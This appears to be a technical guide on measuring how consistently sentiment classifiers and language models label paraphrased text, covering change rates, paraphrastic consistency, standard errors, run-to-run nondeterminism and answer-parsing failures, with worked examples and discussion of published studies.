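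The tester could instead add a "cannot tell" label for both readers and the classifier. This label should be separate from neutral, because a review like "Same as my last one" may express a strong opinion that a reader can't identify. The extra label also creates new boundaries, so a paraphrase could now change the result from positive to "cannot tell". A classifier that gave every review this label would be perfectly consistent, so the tester should check how often the label appears on plain reviews.

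Forcing unclear reviews into an existing category is a worse solution. Nakamura and colleagues warn that this can increase agreement while making the labels less valid. They suggest reporting bounds instead. If 620 of 1,000 reviews are clearly positive and 80 are disputed, the share of positive reviews is between 62% and 70%, depending on how the disputed ones are counted.

The same idea works for label changes. For each of $N$ seed-paraphrase pairs, let $c_i$ be 1 if the label changed and 0 otherwise, and let $a_i$ be 1 if readers dispute the seed's label and 0 otherwise. The share of pairs in which a label change reveals a wrong answer then lies between

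$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-a_i)\,c_i \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i$$

Suppose a random sample of the shop's reviews produces 1,000 valid pairs. The label changes in 37 of the 920 pairs with undisputed seeds and in 24 of the 80 with disputed seeds. The share of pairs with a demonstrated error is then between 3.7% and 6.1%. If the tester wrongly treats a disputed review as clear, the lower bound may be too high, so Nakamura and colleagues recommend treating doubtful texts as ambiguous. But a tester who wants a good result could lower that bound by calling more reviews ambiguous, so the report should give both bounds and the number of disputed reviews.

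## Measuring consistency

Suppose 1,000 pairs from 200 reviews produce 61 label changes. The changes could come from 61 reviews (30.5%) with one change each, or from 13 reviews (6.5%) whose labels changed almost every time, so a tester needs more than one measure.

### Counting changes and correct answers

In these invented results, a classifier with two labels has judged four reviews and five paraphrases of each:

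| Review | Correct label | Label for seed | Labels for paraphrases | Changes | Correct, of six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screen is bright and sharp. | Positive | Positive | 5 positive | 0 | 6 |
| It's a good camera for the price. | Positive | Positive | 4 positive, 1 negative | 1 | 5 |
| I would not buy this phone again. | Negative | Positive | 4 negative, 1 positive | 4 | 4 |
| Great, a phone that needs charging before lunch. | Negative | Positive | 5 positive | 0 | 0 |

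The pairwise change rate is the share of seed-paraphrase pairs whose labels differ. If seed $i$ has $n_i$ paraphrases, and $m_i$ of them get a different label from the seed, then

$$\text{pairwise change rate} = \frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Here it is 5 out of 20, or 25%. The any-change rate is the share of paraphrase sets in which $m_i$ is at least 1, which here is 2 out of 4, or 50%.

Both rates compare every paraphrase with the seed, so one misclassified seed can affect them a lot. The third review accounts for four of the five changes, but the classifier got the seed wrong and those four paraphrases right. Faghih and colleagues therefore also compare the seed's label with the most common label in its set. They call the share of sets where the two differ the mismatch rate. Only the third review has a mismatch, so the rate is 25%. The one changed label in the second review's set does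 not affect it.

The fourth review shows why the tester should report accuracy too. Its label never changes, but the classifier takes the sarcasm literally every time. There are several ways to measure accuracy on a paraphrase set:

- On the seeds alone, the classifier is right about 2 of 4, or 50%.
- Over all 24 wordings, it is right about 15, or 62.5%.
- It is right about all the wordings of one review in four, or 25%.
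- It is right about at least one wording of three reviews in four, or 75%.

The last measure is not good evidence that a sentiment classifier works, because a classifier that guessed at random between two labels would get at least one of six wordings right 98% of the time. Faghih and colleagues use it to test whether a language model has learned a fact, because a model is unlikely to name the capital of France by luck. For the shop, accuracy on all wordings is more useful, because it shows how many reviews the classifier labels correctly however the customer phrases them.

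### The effect of the number of paraphrases

The any-change rate rises with the number of paraphrases, because each one is another chance to find a change. The pairwise change rate does not tend to rise, because each new paraphrase also adds a pair to the total.

As the number of paraphrases per review grows, the any-change rate rises more slowly if the changes are concentrated in a few reviews. The table compares two classifiers that both have a pairwise change rate of 10%. For the first, every paraphrase of every review has a 10% chance of changing the label. For the second, the chance is 50% for a fifth of the reviews and zero for the rest.

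| Paraphrases per seed | Any-change rate, changes spread evenly | Any-change rate, changes concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |

For the same reason, the share of seeds classified correctly in every wording tends to fall as the tester adds paraphrases, while the share classified correctly in at least one wording tends to rise. These figures mean little unless the tester also reports the number of paraphrases per seed.

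Checking usually leaves some sets smaller than others, even if the generator wrote the same number of paraphrases for each seed. The tester can correct for this by asking how often a random choice of $k$ paraphrases from each set would include a change. For a set with $n$ paraphrases and $m$ changes, that chance is

$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If the label changes on one of a seed's five paraphrases, a random choice of three will include that paraphrase 60% of the time. Averaging these chances over all sets with at least three paraphrases gives the any-change rate for three paraphrases per seed. The tester has to leave out smaller sets and report how many there were.

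### The chance that two wordings agree

Srikanth and colleagues' paraphrastic consistency (PC) is the chance that a model gets two wordings of the same problem both right or both wrong. The seed counts the same as any other wording.

Let $q$ be the classifier's accuracy within one paraphrase set. If we draw two wordings at random from that set, the chance that both are right is $q^2$, and the chance that both are wrong is $(1-q)^2$. Adding these gives

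$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 1 - 2q(1-q)$$

PC is the average over all sets, which we write with $E$:

$$PC = 1 - 2E[q(1-q)]$$

When there are only two labels, any two wrong answers are the same, so PC also measures how often the labels agree. With three labels, PC can miss changes from one wrong label to another. Suppose a review is positive, but the classifier labels two of its wordings negative and three neutral. All five labels are wrong, so this set contributes the maximum of 1.00 to PC. To measure agreement between labels instead, the tester can calculate $\sum_l P_l^2$, where $P_l$ is the share of wordings that get label $l$. For this review, that is $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$.

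PC also shows how much of the variation in correctness comes from wording. If we score each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, the variance of the scores within a set is $q(1-q)$. A standard result, the law of total variance, divides the overall variance into the average variance within sets and the variance of accuracy between sets:

$$A(1-A) = E[q(1-q)] + \text{Var}(q)$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy over all wordings, assuming sets of equal size. The first term on the right is due to wording, because the problem is the same throughout a set. The second is due to differences between problems, such as some being harder. Since $E[q(1-q)]$ equals $(1-PC)/2$, the share of the variance due to wording is

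$$\frac{E[q(1-q)]}{A(1-A)} = \frac{1 - PC}{2A(1-A)}$$

### Three classifiers with the same accuracy

The following example is similar to one that Srikanth and colleagues use. Three classifiers each label ten sets of five wordings, and each is right 80% of the time:

- Classifier A is right about every wording in eight sets and wrong about every wording in two.
- Classifier B is right about four of the five wordings in every set.
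- Classifier C has an accuracy of 1.0 in six sets, 0.8 in two and 0.2 in two.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all 50 wordings | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Sets with every wording right | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Sets with at least one wording right | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| PC | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.872 |
| Share of variance due to wording | 0% | 100% | 40% |

For classifier C, $q(1-q)$ is 0.16 in four of the ten sets and zero in the others. The average is 0.064, so PC is $1 - 2 \times 0.064 = 0.872$.

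Classifier B has the lowest PC possible at its accuracy. For accuracy $A$, the minimum is $1 - 2A(1-A)$, which is 0.68 at 80% accuracy but 0.905 at 95%, so the tester should always report PC together with accuracy. At a PC of 0.90, wording accounts for 31% of the variance if the classifier is 80% accurate, but 89% if it is 94% accurate.

The formula for PC allows the same wording to be drawn twice, and a wording always agrees with itself. In a set of five, this happens in a fifth of draws and makes the classifier look more consistent. Counting only pairs of different wordings gives a fairer result for small sets. Each of classifier B's sets contains ten such pairs. The four wordings it classifies correctly form six pairs that agree, and the one it gets wrong disagrees with each of those four, so the agreement is 6 out of 10, or 0.60 instead of 0.68. In general, the correction multiplies $q(1-q)$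 by $n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is now the number of wordings in the set. For classifier C, it lowers 0.872 to 0.84. The correction matters less for larger sets. Srikanth and colleagues used sets of about eight paraphrases, for which it would lower a PC of 0.90 to about 0.89.

### Training and the source of the paraphrases

Srikanth and colleagues measured PC with 7,782 paraphrases that people had written for 1,000 reasoning problems. The most accurate model they tested, a version of RoBERTa, had a PC of about 0.9. No model had both high accuracy and high PC.

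PC did not always rise with accuracy. RoBERTa models trained on 5% or less of the examples for a task gave the same answer to every problem, so they were highly consistent but only about 50% accurate. As the model saw more examples and began to distinguish between problems, its accuracy rose and its PC fell. Additional general training on text, before the model learned the task, improved both.

Two older language models also paraphrased the problems. On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on these paraphrases than on the human ones. The human paraphrases changed the words and sentence structure more, partly because the writers could see how much their wording overlapped with the original as they typed. The writers also saw the whole problem, while the language models saw only the sentence to reword. A test that relies on machine paraphrases may therefore overestimate how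 consistent a classifier is when people reword a text.

Srikanth and colleagues chose the 1,000 problems evenly across levels of model confidence, then weighted the results to match the levels found in an ordinary test set. The shop can likewise weight its results to match its real reviews if it needs one overall figure. If the pairwise change rate is 4% for plain reviews and 10% for sarcastic ones, and the test includes equal numbers of both, the unweighted rate is 7%. If only 3% of real reviews are sarcastic, the weighted rate is $0.97 \times 4\% + 0.03 \times 10\%$, or about 4.2%.

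Some measures are harder to interpret. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) gave language models each multiple-choice question in three wordings, with the choices in eight orders. Choi calculated the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings, averaged it over all questions, and took the negative logarithm to base 2, so each extra point means the average standard deviation has halved. On mathematics questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.92 (an average standard deviation of 0.26) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.16 (0.03). But Choi kept only questions on which Llama 3.1 8B had been inconsistent, so the results exaggerate how often models respond to wording and probably make Llama look worse compared with the others.

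### Small changes in accuracy can hide many changed answers

Faghih and colleagues compared these measures for 13 language models on factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy over all wordings usually differed from accuracy on the original wording by less than 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. Yet up to 47% of the sets contained conflicting answers. These are some of their results for school mathematics problems:

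| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Right on every wording | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.8% | 71.4% | 39.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 62.7% | 58.3% | 22.2% | 17.7% |

The published shares of sets with conflicting answers are probably too low. The figure for GPT-4.1 is 15%, but the model was right on the original wording of 94% of the problems and on every wording of only 70%, so its answers must have conflicted in at least 24% of the sets. The figure for Qwen3 0.6B is 47%, but more detailed results in the paper's appendix imply about 65%.

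However, some of the conflicts may come from faulty paraphrases. People disagreed with 7.6% of the pairs the researchers' filters had accepted for these problems, and each problem had 8.4 paraphrases on average. If the faults were spread at random, about half of the sets would contain at least one faulty paraphrase. That could explain much of GPT-4.1's fall from 94% to 70%. It would also help explain why average accuracy fell by a similar amount, between 3.3 and 6.4 points, for all 13 models, whether strong or weak. The mismatch rate is more reliable because one bad paraphrase rarely changes the most common answer.

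Changes in individual answers can cancel out, leaving accuracy the same. On a set of factual questions, Qwen3 1.7B had the same accuracy, 16.9%, on the original wording as it did when scored on its most common answer across wordings. But the two answers got different grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted) for 23.1% of the questions. The published rates imply that about 5.7% of the questions went from correct to one of the other grades, and about the same share went the other way. The remaining half of the mismatches were switches between incorrect and not attempted, which PC would count as agreement.

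A classifier's accuracy can stay almost the same when inputs are paraphrased, even though some of its answers change. *SecJev* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that classify security data, such as network traffic, on 1,400 examples, using both the original question and a paraphrase. The largest model's accuracy barely changed, from 90.71% to 90.64%, but 50 of its answers did. Of these, 25 went from right to wrong, 24 from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. On one task, detecting manipulated messages from vehicles, the model changed 23 of 100 answers while its accuracy moved by only one percentage point.

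### When paraphrasing improves accuracy

Shroff's experiment with Yelp reviews shows that when paraphrasing changes a classifier's labels, most of the changes can be corrections. Shroff had a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, paraphrase 2,500 positive and 2,500 negative reviews once each. A RoBERTa classifier trained on tweets labelled 82.2% of the originals correctly and 88.0% of the paraphrases. Its label changed between original and paraphrase for 573 of the 5,000 reviews, or 11.5%.

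Shroff divides the 573 changes into 291 improvements and 282 losses, but these numbers can't be right. They would produce a net gain of 9 correct labels, or about 0.2 percentage points. The reported gain of 5.8 points is about 290 labels. Let $c$ be the number of corrections and $e$ the number of new errors. If every label change made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, then

$$c + e = 573 \quad\text{and}\quad c - e = 290$$

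Adding these equations and dividing by 2 gives about 432 corrections, which leaves about 141 new errors. The published 291 is close to the net gain, and subtracting 291 from 573 gives 282, so Shroff may have mistaken the net gain for the number of improvements.

| | Paraphrase labelled correctly | Paraphrase labelled incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Original labelled correctly | 3,969 | 141 |
| Original labelled incorrectly | 432 | 458 |

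The true split may be different, because the classifier can also answer neutral, while the Yelp reviews are only positive or negative. If the classifier's answer for a positive review changed from neutral to negative, both answers were wrong. Any such changes would reduce the numbers of corrections and new errors equally, so there were between about 290 and 432 corrections and at most about 141 new errors.

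A tester should not paraphrase only the texts that a classifier already gets right, because the paraphrases could then only add errors. If Shroff had done that, the classifier's accuracy would have fallen from 100% to about 96.6%, and the same paraphrases would have seemed to do harm.

Shroff's explanation, that the paraphrases removed quirks of style and so looked more like the short texts this classifier had learned from, is plausible. But the other results support it only partly:

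| Classifier | Paraphrases by | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Qwen3.5-4B | 82.2% | 88.0% |
| RoBERTa | Gemma4-E4B | 82.2% | 86.0% |
| VADER | Qwen3.5-4B | 70.1% | 73.4% |
| VADER | Gemma4-E4B | 70.1% | 68.4% |

VADER uses a word list and fixed rules, so training on tweets cannot explain why it did better with Qwen's paraphrases. It did worse with Gemma's, which suggests that the words each generator chose also mattered.

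The generators may instead have made lukewarm reviews more clearly positive or negative, which would raise accuracy if Shroff counted neutral answers as errors. To test this, people could rate how strong the opinion is in a sample of originals and paraphrases without knowing which were which. To test Shroff's explanation, researchers could run the same paraphrases through a classifier trained on Yelp reviews. If the paraphrases helped by matching the first classifier's style, the Yelp classifier's accuracy should rise much less, or even fall.

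### Margins of error

The shop's 200 plain reviews, with five paraphrases each, give 1,000 pairs. Suppose the pairwise change rate is 10%. With different reviews, the tester would have got a slightly different rate, and the standard error measures how large such differences typically are. The usual formula gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{1000}} = 0.0095$$

or 0.95 percentage points. This formula assumes that the 1,000 pairs are independent, but paraphrases of the same review tend to change label together. They share a seed, so if the classifier gave the seed an unusual label, all five pairs may count as changes. If the seed has a small margin, all five paraphrases are also likely to be close to the decision boundary.

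Let $\rho$ be the correlation between label changes in the same set, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. For $N$ seeds with $n$ paraphrases each and a change rate of $p$, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{Nn}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 1,000 pairs give only as much information as 333 independent ones, and the standard error for the shop is 1.6 points instead of 0.95. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it is about 6.8% to 13.2% instead of 8.1% to 11.9%.

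With the same change rate and correlation, new reviews improve precision much more than extra paraphrases do:

| Seeds | Paraphrases per seed | Pairs | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.64 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.57 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 |

Using one paraphrase per seed review gives the most precise pairwise change rate for a given number of pairs. But it can't show whether the changes are concentrated in a few reviews, and it requires more seed reviews, which take more work to find and label than paraphrases take to generate.

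Ignoring these correlations can make standard errors much too small. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for language models' scores with and without allowing for related questions. On a test that asks the same mathematics problems in several languages, much like a set of paraphrases, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the usual one. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was 3.05 times the usual one.

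The tester can estimate the standard error without knowing $\rho$. If all sets are the same size, the tester can calculate the share of changed paraphrases for each seed and divide the standard deviation of the 200 shares by $\sqrt{200}$. The same method works for the any-change rate, the mismatch rate and PC, because each is an average of one value per seed.

If the sets differ in size, or the measure is a ratio such as the share of variance due to wording, the tester can resample by seed:

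1. Draw 200 seeds at random from the original 200, allowing repeats.
2. Include all the paraphrases of each seed drawn, as many times as the seed appears.
3. Calculate the measure.
4. Repeat these steps 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing individual paraphrases instead of whole sets would again treat the paraphrases as independent. Resampling also fails when no labels change, because every repetition gives zero. In that case, a rough upper limit for the any-change rate is $3/N$, or 1.5% for 200 seeds.

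None of these methods covers every source of uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied tests that use language models to score answers. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that also accounted for the choice of scoring model and the wording of its instructions. Adding more test items does not reduce that uncertainty. The choice of paraphrase generator creates a similar problem for the shop. If one generator's paraphrases give a change rate of 8% and another's give 14%, a standard error of 1.6 points for either result does not indicate what rate a third generator would give.

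A prompted classifier can also change its answer when the wording stays the same. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calls this randomness "prediction noise" and distinguishes it from "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions. Classifying each text several times reduces only the prediction noise, so it cannot make up for having too few reviews.

### Comparing two classifiers

If the shop wants to know which of two classifiers is more consistent, it should give both the same paraphrases. Some reviews are hard to reword without changing the label of either classifier, and a paired comparison removes much of the variation this causes. For each seed, the tester subtracts one classifier's share of changed paraphrases from the other's, then calculates the average difference and its standard error. If $r$ is the correlation between the two classifiers' shares, the standard error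 of the difference is

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2r\,SE_1\,SE_2}$$

Suppose the two classifiers have change rates of 10% and 7%, with standard errors of 1.64 and 1.40 points. If they were tested on different reviews, $r$ would be zero and the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points. The confidence interval for the 3-point difference would run from about −1.2 to 7.2, so the shop could not tell which classifier was more consistent. If they were tested on the same reviews and $r$ were 0.6, the standard error would fall to 1.4 points and the interval would run from 0.3 to 5.7. The second classifier would then probably be more consistent, but perhaps only slightly.

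The seeds must not favor either classifier. Choosing reviews that are borderline for only one of them would make that classifier look less stable.

The tester can also estimate in advance how small a difference the test is likely to detect. Kaplan (2026) did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which measured how further training had changed language models' behaviour. For each of two kinds of behaviour, Kaplan asked 30 questions in six wordings each, then resampled whole questions. A test that uses a 95% confidence interval has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 3.9 points in the shop's paired comparison. Detecting a difference half that size, about 1.9 points, would take four times as many seeds, or 800.

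If the test finds no clear difference, that does not show that the classifiers are equally consistent. Kaplan reports how large a difference could still exist, using the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. If the interval for the shop's two classifiers ran from −1.5 to 3 points, a difference of up to 3 points would remain plausible.

Comparing more than two classifiers increases the risk of a false alarm. Six classifiers form 15 pairs. If all six were equally consistent and the 15 comparisons were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one comparison would appear significant at the usual 5% level. A simple correction is to divide 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.33% for each. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a single statistical model that handles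 any number of classifiers and accounts for related questions. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes standard methods for paired comparisons, related items and multiple tests, so the shop would not have to write them.

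## Finding out why a label changed and what it shows

A changed label has at least five possible causes, and only some of them are faults in the classifier. The tester can check for them in this order:

| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The paraphrase is invalid | New readers label each version separately | They give the two versions different labels |
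| The classifier's answers vary at random | Classify each identical text several times | The label also changes with no rewording |
| The scoring program misread an answer | Read the classifier's full output | The output contains a different label, or none |
| The text is borderline or disputed | Check the seed's margin and the readers' labels | The margin is small, or the readers disagree |
| The classifier relies on a surface cue | Change one word at a time, in this review and in others | The label follows the word across many reviews |

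The first step is to check whether the paraphrase is valid, because if it isn't, there is nothing else to explain. Cues come last because almost any two wordings differ by some word that looks suspicious, which makes a cue the easiest explanation to invent.

Take the rewording "I expected less, but the battery lasts two days", which the shop's classifier labels negative. All five readers called it positive, so the paraphrase is valid. A small neural classifier on the shop's own computer normally gives a text the same score every time, and it produces numbers, so there is no written answer to misread. The seed scored 0.81, well away from the boundary. That leaves a cue, and the tester can look for it by changing one part of the sentence at a time. These scores, apart from the first, are invented:

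| Wording | Positive score |
|---|---|
| I expected less, but the battery lasts two days. | 0.46 |
| I expected less. The battery lasts two days. | 0.52 |
| I expected one day, but the battery lasts two. | 0.78 |

Removing "but" raises the score by 0.06, and removing "less" raises it by 0.32, so "less" is the more likely cause. One review can't confirm this, because the last version also added "one day". The tester should replace "less" in about 30 other positive reviews and, for comparison, replace an unrelated word in the same reviews. If the first edit raises most of the scores and the second does not, the classifier relies on "less".

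### Classifying identical text again

Prompted language models need the rerun control most. Some labels will change between runs at a temperature above 0, and some may change even at 0, although many users assume that the answers will then be identical.

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can answer the same question differently even at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. Five models answered the same multiple-choice questions ten times under these settings, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. When the prompt included a few worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times for 99.6% of questions about whether a path returns to its starting point, but for only 50% of college mathematics questions. Longer answers were less stable, so a classifier that writes only a label should vary less than one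 that explains its reasoning first.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the problem to rounding. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of a calculation can affect the total. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order of the additions. The same review can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times.

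According to *GYROval* (2026), a lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. When it used software that keeps the order of the calculations the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Testers who host a model can use such software too, but it slows the model by about 34% on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Users of commercial services usually don't have this option.

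Testers may not control the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on an economics exam, describes sending GPT-5.5 a temperature that the model does not support and getting no error message. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the setting has no effect on its reasoning model. When a report gives the temperature as 0, the provider may therefore have ignored that setting.

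Current models also differ in how repeatable their labels are. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Kimi K3 gave more repeatable labels than Qwen 3.8 27B. The shop has to measure the repeatability of its own classifier at the temperature it will use with customers. If it set the temperature to 0 only for the test, it would be testing a different system from the one customers will use.

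Rounding matters most for borderline texts. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four open models 50 times on each of ten questions, with other requests running alongside. The probability of a word varied noticeably between runs when it was roughly between 0.1 and 0.9, and hardly at all when it was close to 0 or 1. The raw scores varied by similar amounts across the whole range, but softmax converts the same change in score into a smaller change in probability near 0 or 1. At temperature 0, such small variations can change a one-word label only if the top two labels have nearly equal scores.

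Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run could indicate how much the answers would vary across reruns, which would make many of those reruns unnecessary. But the probabilities that commercial services report also vary for identical inputs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks and got fluctuating values.

### Separating random changes from the effect of wording

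When a seed and its paraphrase get different labels, the cause may be the wording or the classifier's random variation, which can be large. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at temperature 0, GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats and 57% of runs with altered inputs. These figures count any difference in the text of an answer, so they would probably be lower for one-word labels.

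Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separated the effect of rewording from variation between repeated runs for 25 language-model judges, which are classifiers too. Each judge assessed each item four times, twice under each of two wordings of its instructions. *JudgeSense* measured the effect of rewording as the judge's agreement with itself across wordings minus its agreement under identical wording. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most of all when the judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5.

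The shop can adapt this by classifying every seed and every paraphrase twice. If the label changes between the two runs for 3% of texts, and differs between seed and paraphrase for 10% of pairs, rewording accounts for about 7 of those 10 percentage points.

With two labels, a little algebra shows what the subtraction measures. Let $a$ be the chance that the classifier labels the seed positive on any one run, and $b$ the same chance for the paraphrase. If the runs are independent, one run of each gives different labels with probability $a(1-b) + b(1-a)$. Two runs of the seed differ with probability $2a(1-a)$, and two runs of the paraphrase with probability $2b(1-b)$. Subtracting the average of these two leaves

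$$a(1-b) + b(1-a) - \bigl[a(1-a) + b(1-b)\bigr] = (a-b)^2$$

The result is zero if rewording makes no difference, however noisy the classifier is. But noise also brings $a$ and $b$ closer together, which can hide a real effect. Suppose the seed's raw score for positive is 1 point above its score for negative, and a rewording puts it 1 point below:

| Temperature | Chance of positive, seed and paraphrase | Change between identical runs | Change between wordings | Difference |
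|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% and 0.7% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 97 points |
| 1 | 73% and 27% | 39% | 61% | 21 points |

The rewording changes the raw scores equally in both rows, but the classifier looks far less sensitive to wording at the higher temperature. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw a similar result with one judge that they ran inside an agent program. Its agreement with itself fell faster than its agreement across wordings, so the estimated effect of wording shrank. They do not interpret the difference between the two when a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time, and the shop could adopt the same limit.

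To find out why a single label changed, the tester can run the seed and the paraphrase ten times each. If the seed comes out positive every time and the paraphrase never does, the wording is responsible. If the seed comes out positive six times and the paraphrase four, the tester can't tell whether the wording caused the change. Some studies use more runs. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026) describes asking 15 questions about bird flu 30 times each, then five rewordings of every question 30 times each.

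A majority verdict can mislead even when it comes from many runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent sets of instructions, with 20 trials of each, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. If a judge was evenly split on an item, the two majorities would often differ by chance, so the tester should compare the full counts and not just the majority verdicts.

### When the scoring program misreads an answer

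A prompted classifier writes text, and a program has to find the label in it. Suppose a paraphrased review ends with "Does anyone else have to charge theirs before lunch?" and the model replies with advice on saving battery power. A program that records neutral when it can't find a label will show a change from negative to neutral, although the model never gave a label. A program that searches for the word "positive" will record a positive label when the model replies "This is not a positive review".

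Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured how often the format fails while the label survives. Eight open models sorted 4,000 news excerpts into four categories and had to return the answer in JSON, a strict format that other programs can read. The instructions came in four equivalent wordings, and each model ran three times with each. These are the results for two of the models:

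| Model and wording | Readable JSON | Same category as with the original wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 98.6% | |
| Qwen2.5 7B, first rewording | 31.2% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, second rewording | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, third rewording | 30.9% | 95.3% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 97.1% | |
| Mistral 7B, first rewording | 96.0% | 91.8% |
| Mistral 7B, second rewording | 97.5% | 92.8% |
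| Mistral 7B, third rewording | 96.8% | 90.8% |

In one example, Qwen correctly chose "Sports" but left out the brackets around a list. A program that accepted only valid JSON would have found no category in more than two thirds of Qwen's answers to the first and third rewordings. Maiti and Chowdhury instead used a program that looked for a category anywhere in the output.

The rerun control shows that wording also had some effect on the categories themselves, though the missing JSON was by far the larger problem. With the original wording, Qwen chose the same category in all three runs for 97.7% of the excerpts, which is higher than its agreement with any of the rewordings.

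The results for another model, Olmo 3 7B, are harder to interpret. After rewording, it gave its original category for only 20% to 35% of excerpts, which Maiti and Chowdhury take as a sign that rewording affected its decisions as well as the format of its output. But it was hardly more consistent when the wording stayed the same. It produced JSON in all three runs for 34.7% of excerpts and a stable category for 34.0%. The tolerant program may have failed to find a category when the JSON was missing.

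Those experiments reworded the instructions, while *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* (Liu and Meng, 2026) also reworded the content of the request. The paper tested five small models at temperature 0 on its benchmark, PARACONSIST, which contains 150 requests with five rewordings each. When reworded requests called for a bare label or a single choice, only about 22% of the answers contained the correct label. About 78% fell outside the permitted answers, often because the model replied in conversational prose. These shares add up to 100%, which leaves no room for permitted but wrong answers, so the 78% may include some ordinary mistakes.

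The shop's scoring program should accept an output only if it consists of one label, ignoring capitals and punctuation. A person can read the other outputs. The tester should count missing answers and refusals separately, and never label them neutral.

### How much sensitivity is a scoring error?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity of language models to wording comes from the scoring method. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using GPT-4o to write 12 versions of the instructions. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options. In the alternative method, the model wrote its own answer, and another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether that answer was correct.

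On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the model Gemma 2 under the conventional method ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for Gemini's judgments, but 12 results with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. The range was probably 1.7 points, though most of the original variation disappeared even if 17 is correct.

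A language-model judge isn't essential. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions ranked models across the 12 versions almost the same way the judge did. A judge can also add instability, as the experiments with reworded judging instructions show.

Individual answers can also change while overall accuracy stays stable. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to all 12 versions of 300 questions. The answers were all correct or all incorrect for 73% of the questions, and mixed for the other 27%. On a set of very difficult science questions, 48% had mixed results. They present this as evidence that wording has little effect, but an any-change rate of 27% would worry the shop.

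The argument applies only partly to reworded reviews. Some of the 12 versions changed the expected form of the answer, such as from letters to numbers, so a rigid scoring rule was bound to fail on some of them. The shop's test keeps the instructions and label names the same, so scoring errors can arise only if a reworded review changes how the model replies. VADER and neural classifiers trained on fixed labels do not produce a written answer, so this explanation does not apply to them.

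Even with a fixed answer format, some models are more sensitive to wording than others. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither" as answers. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to the wording.

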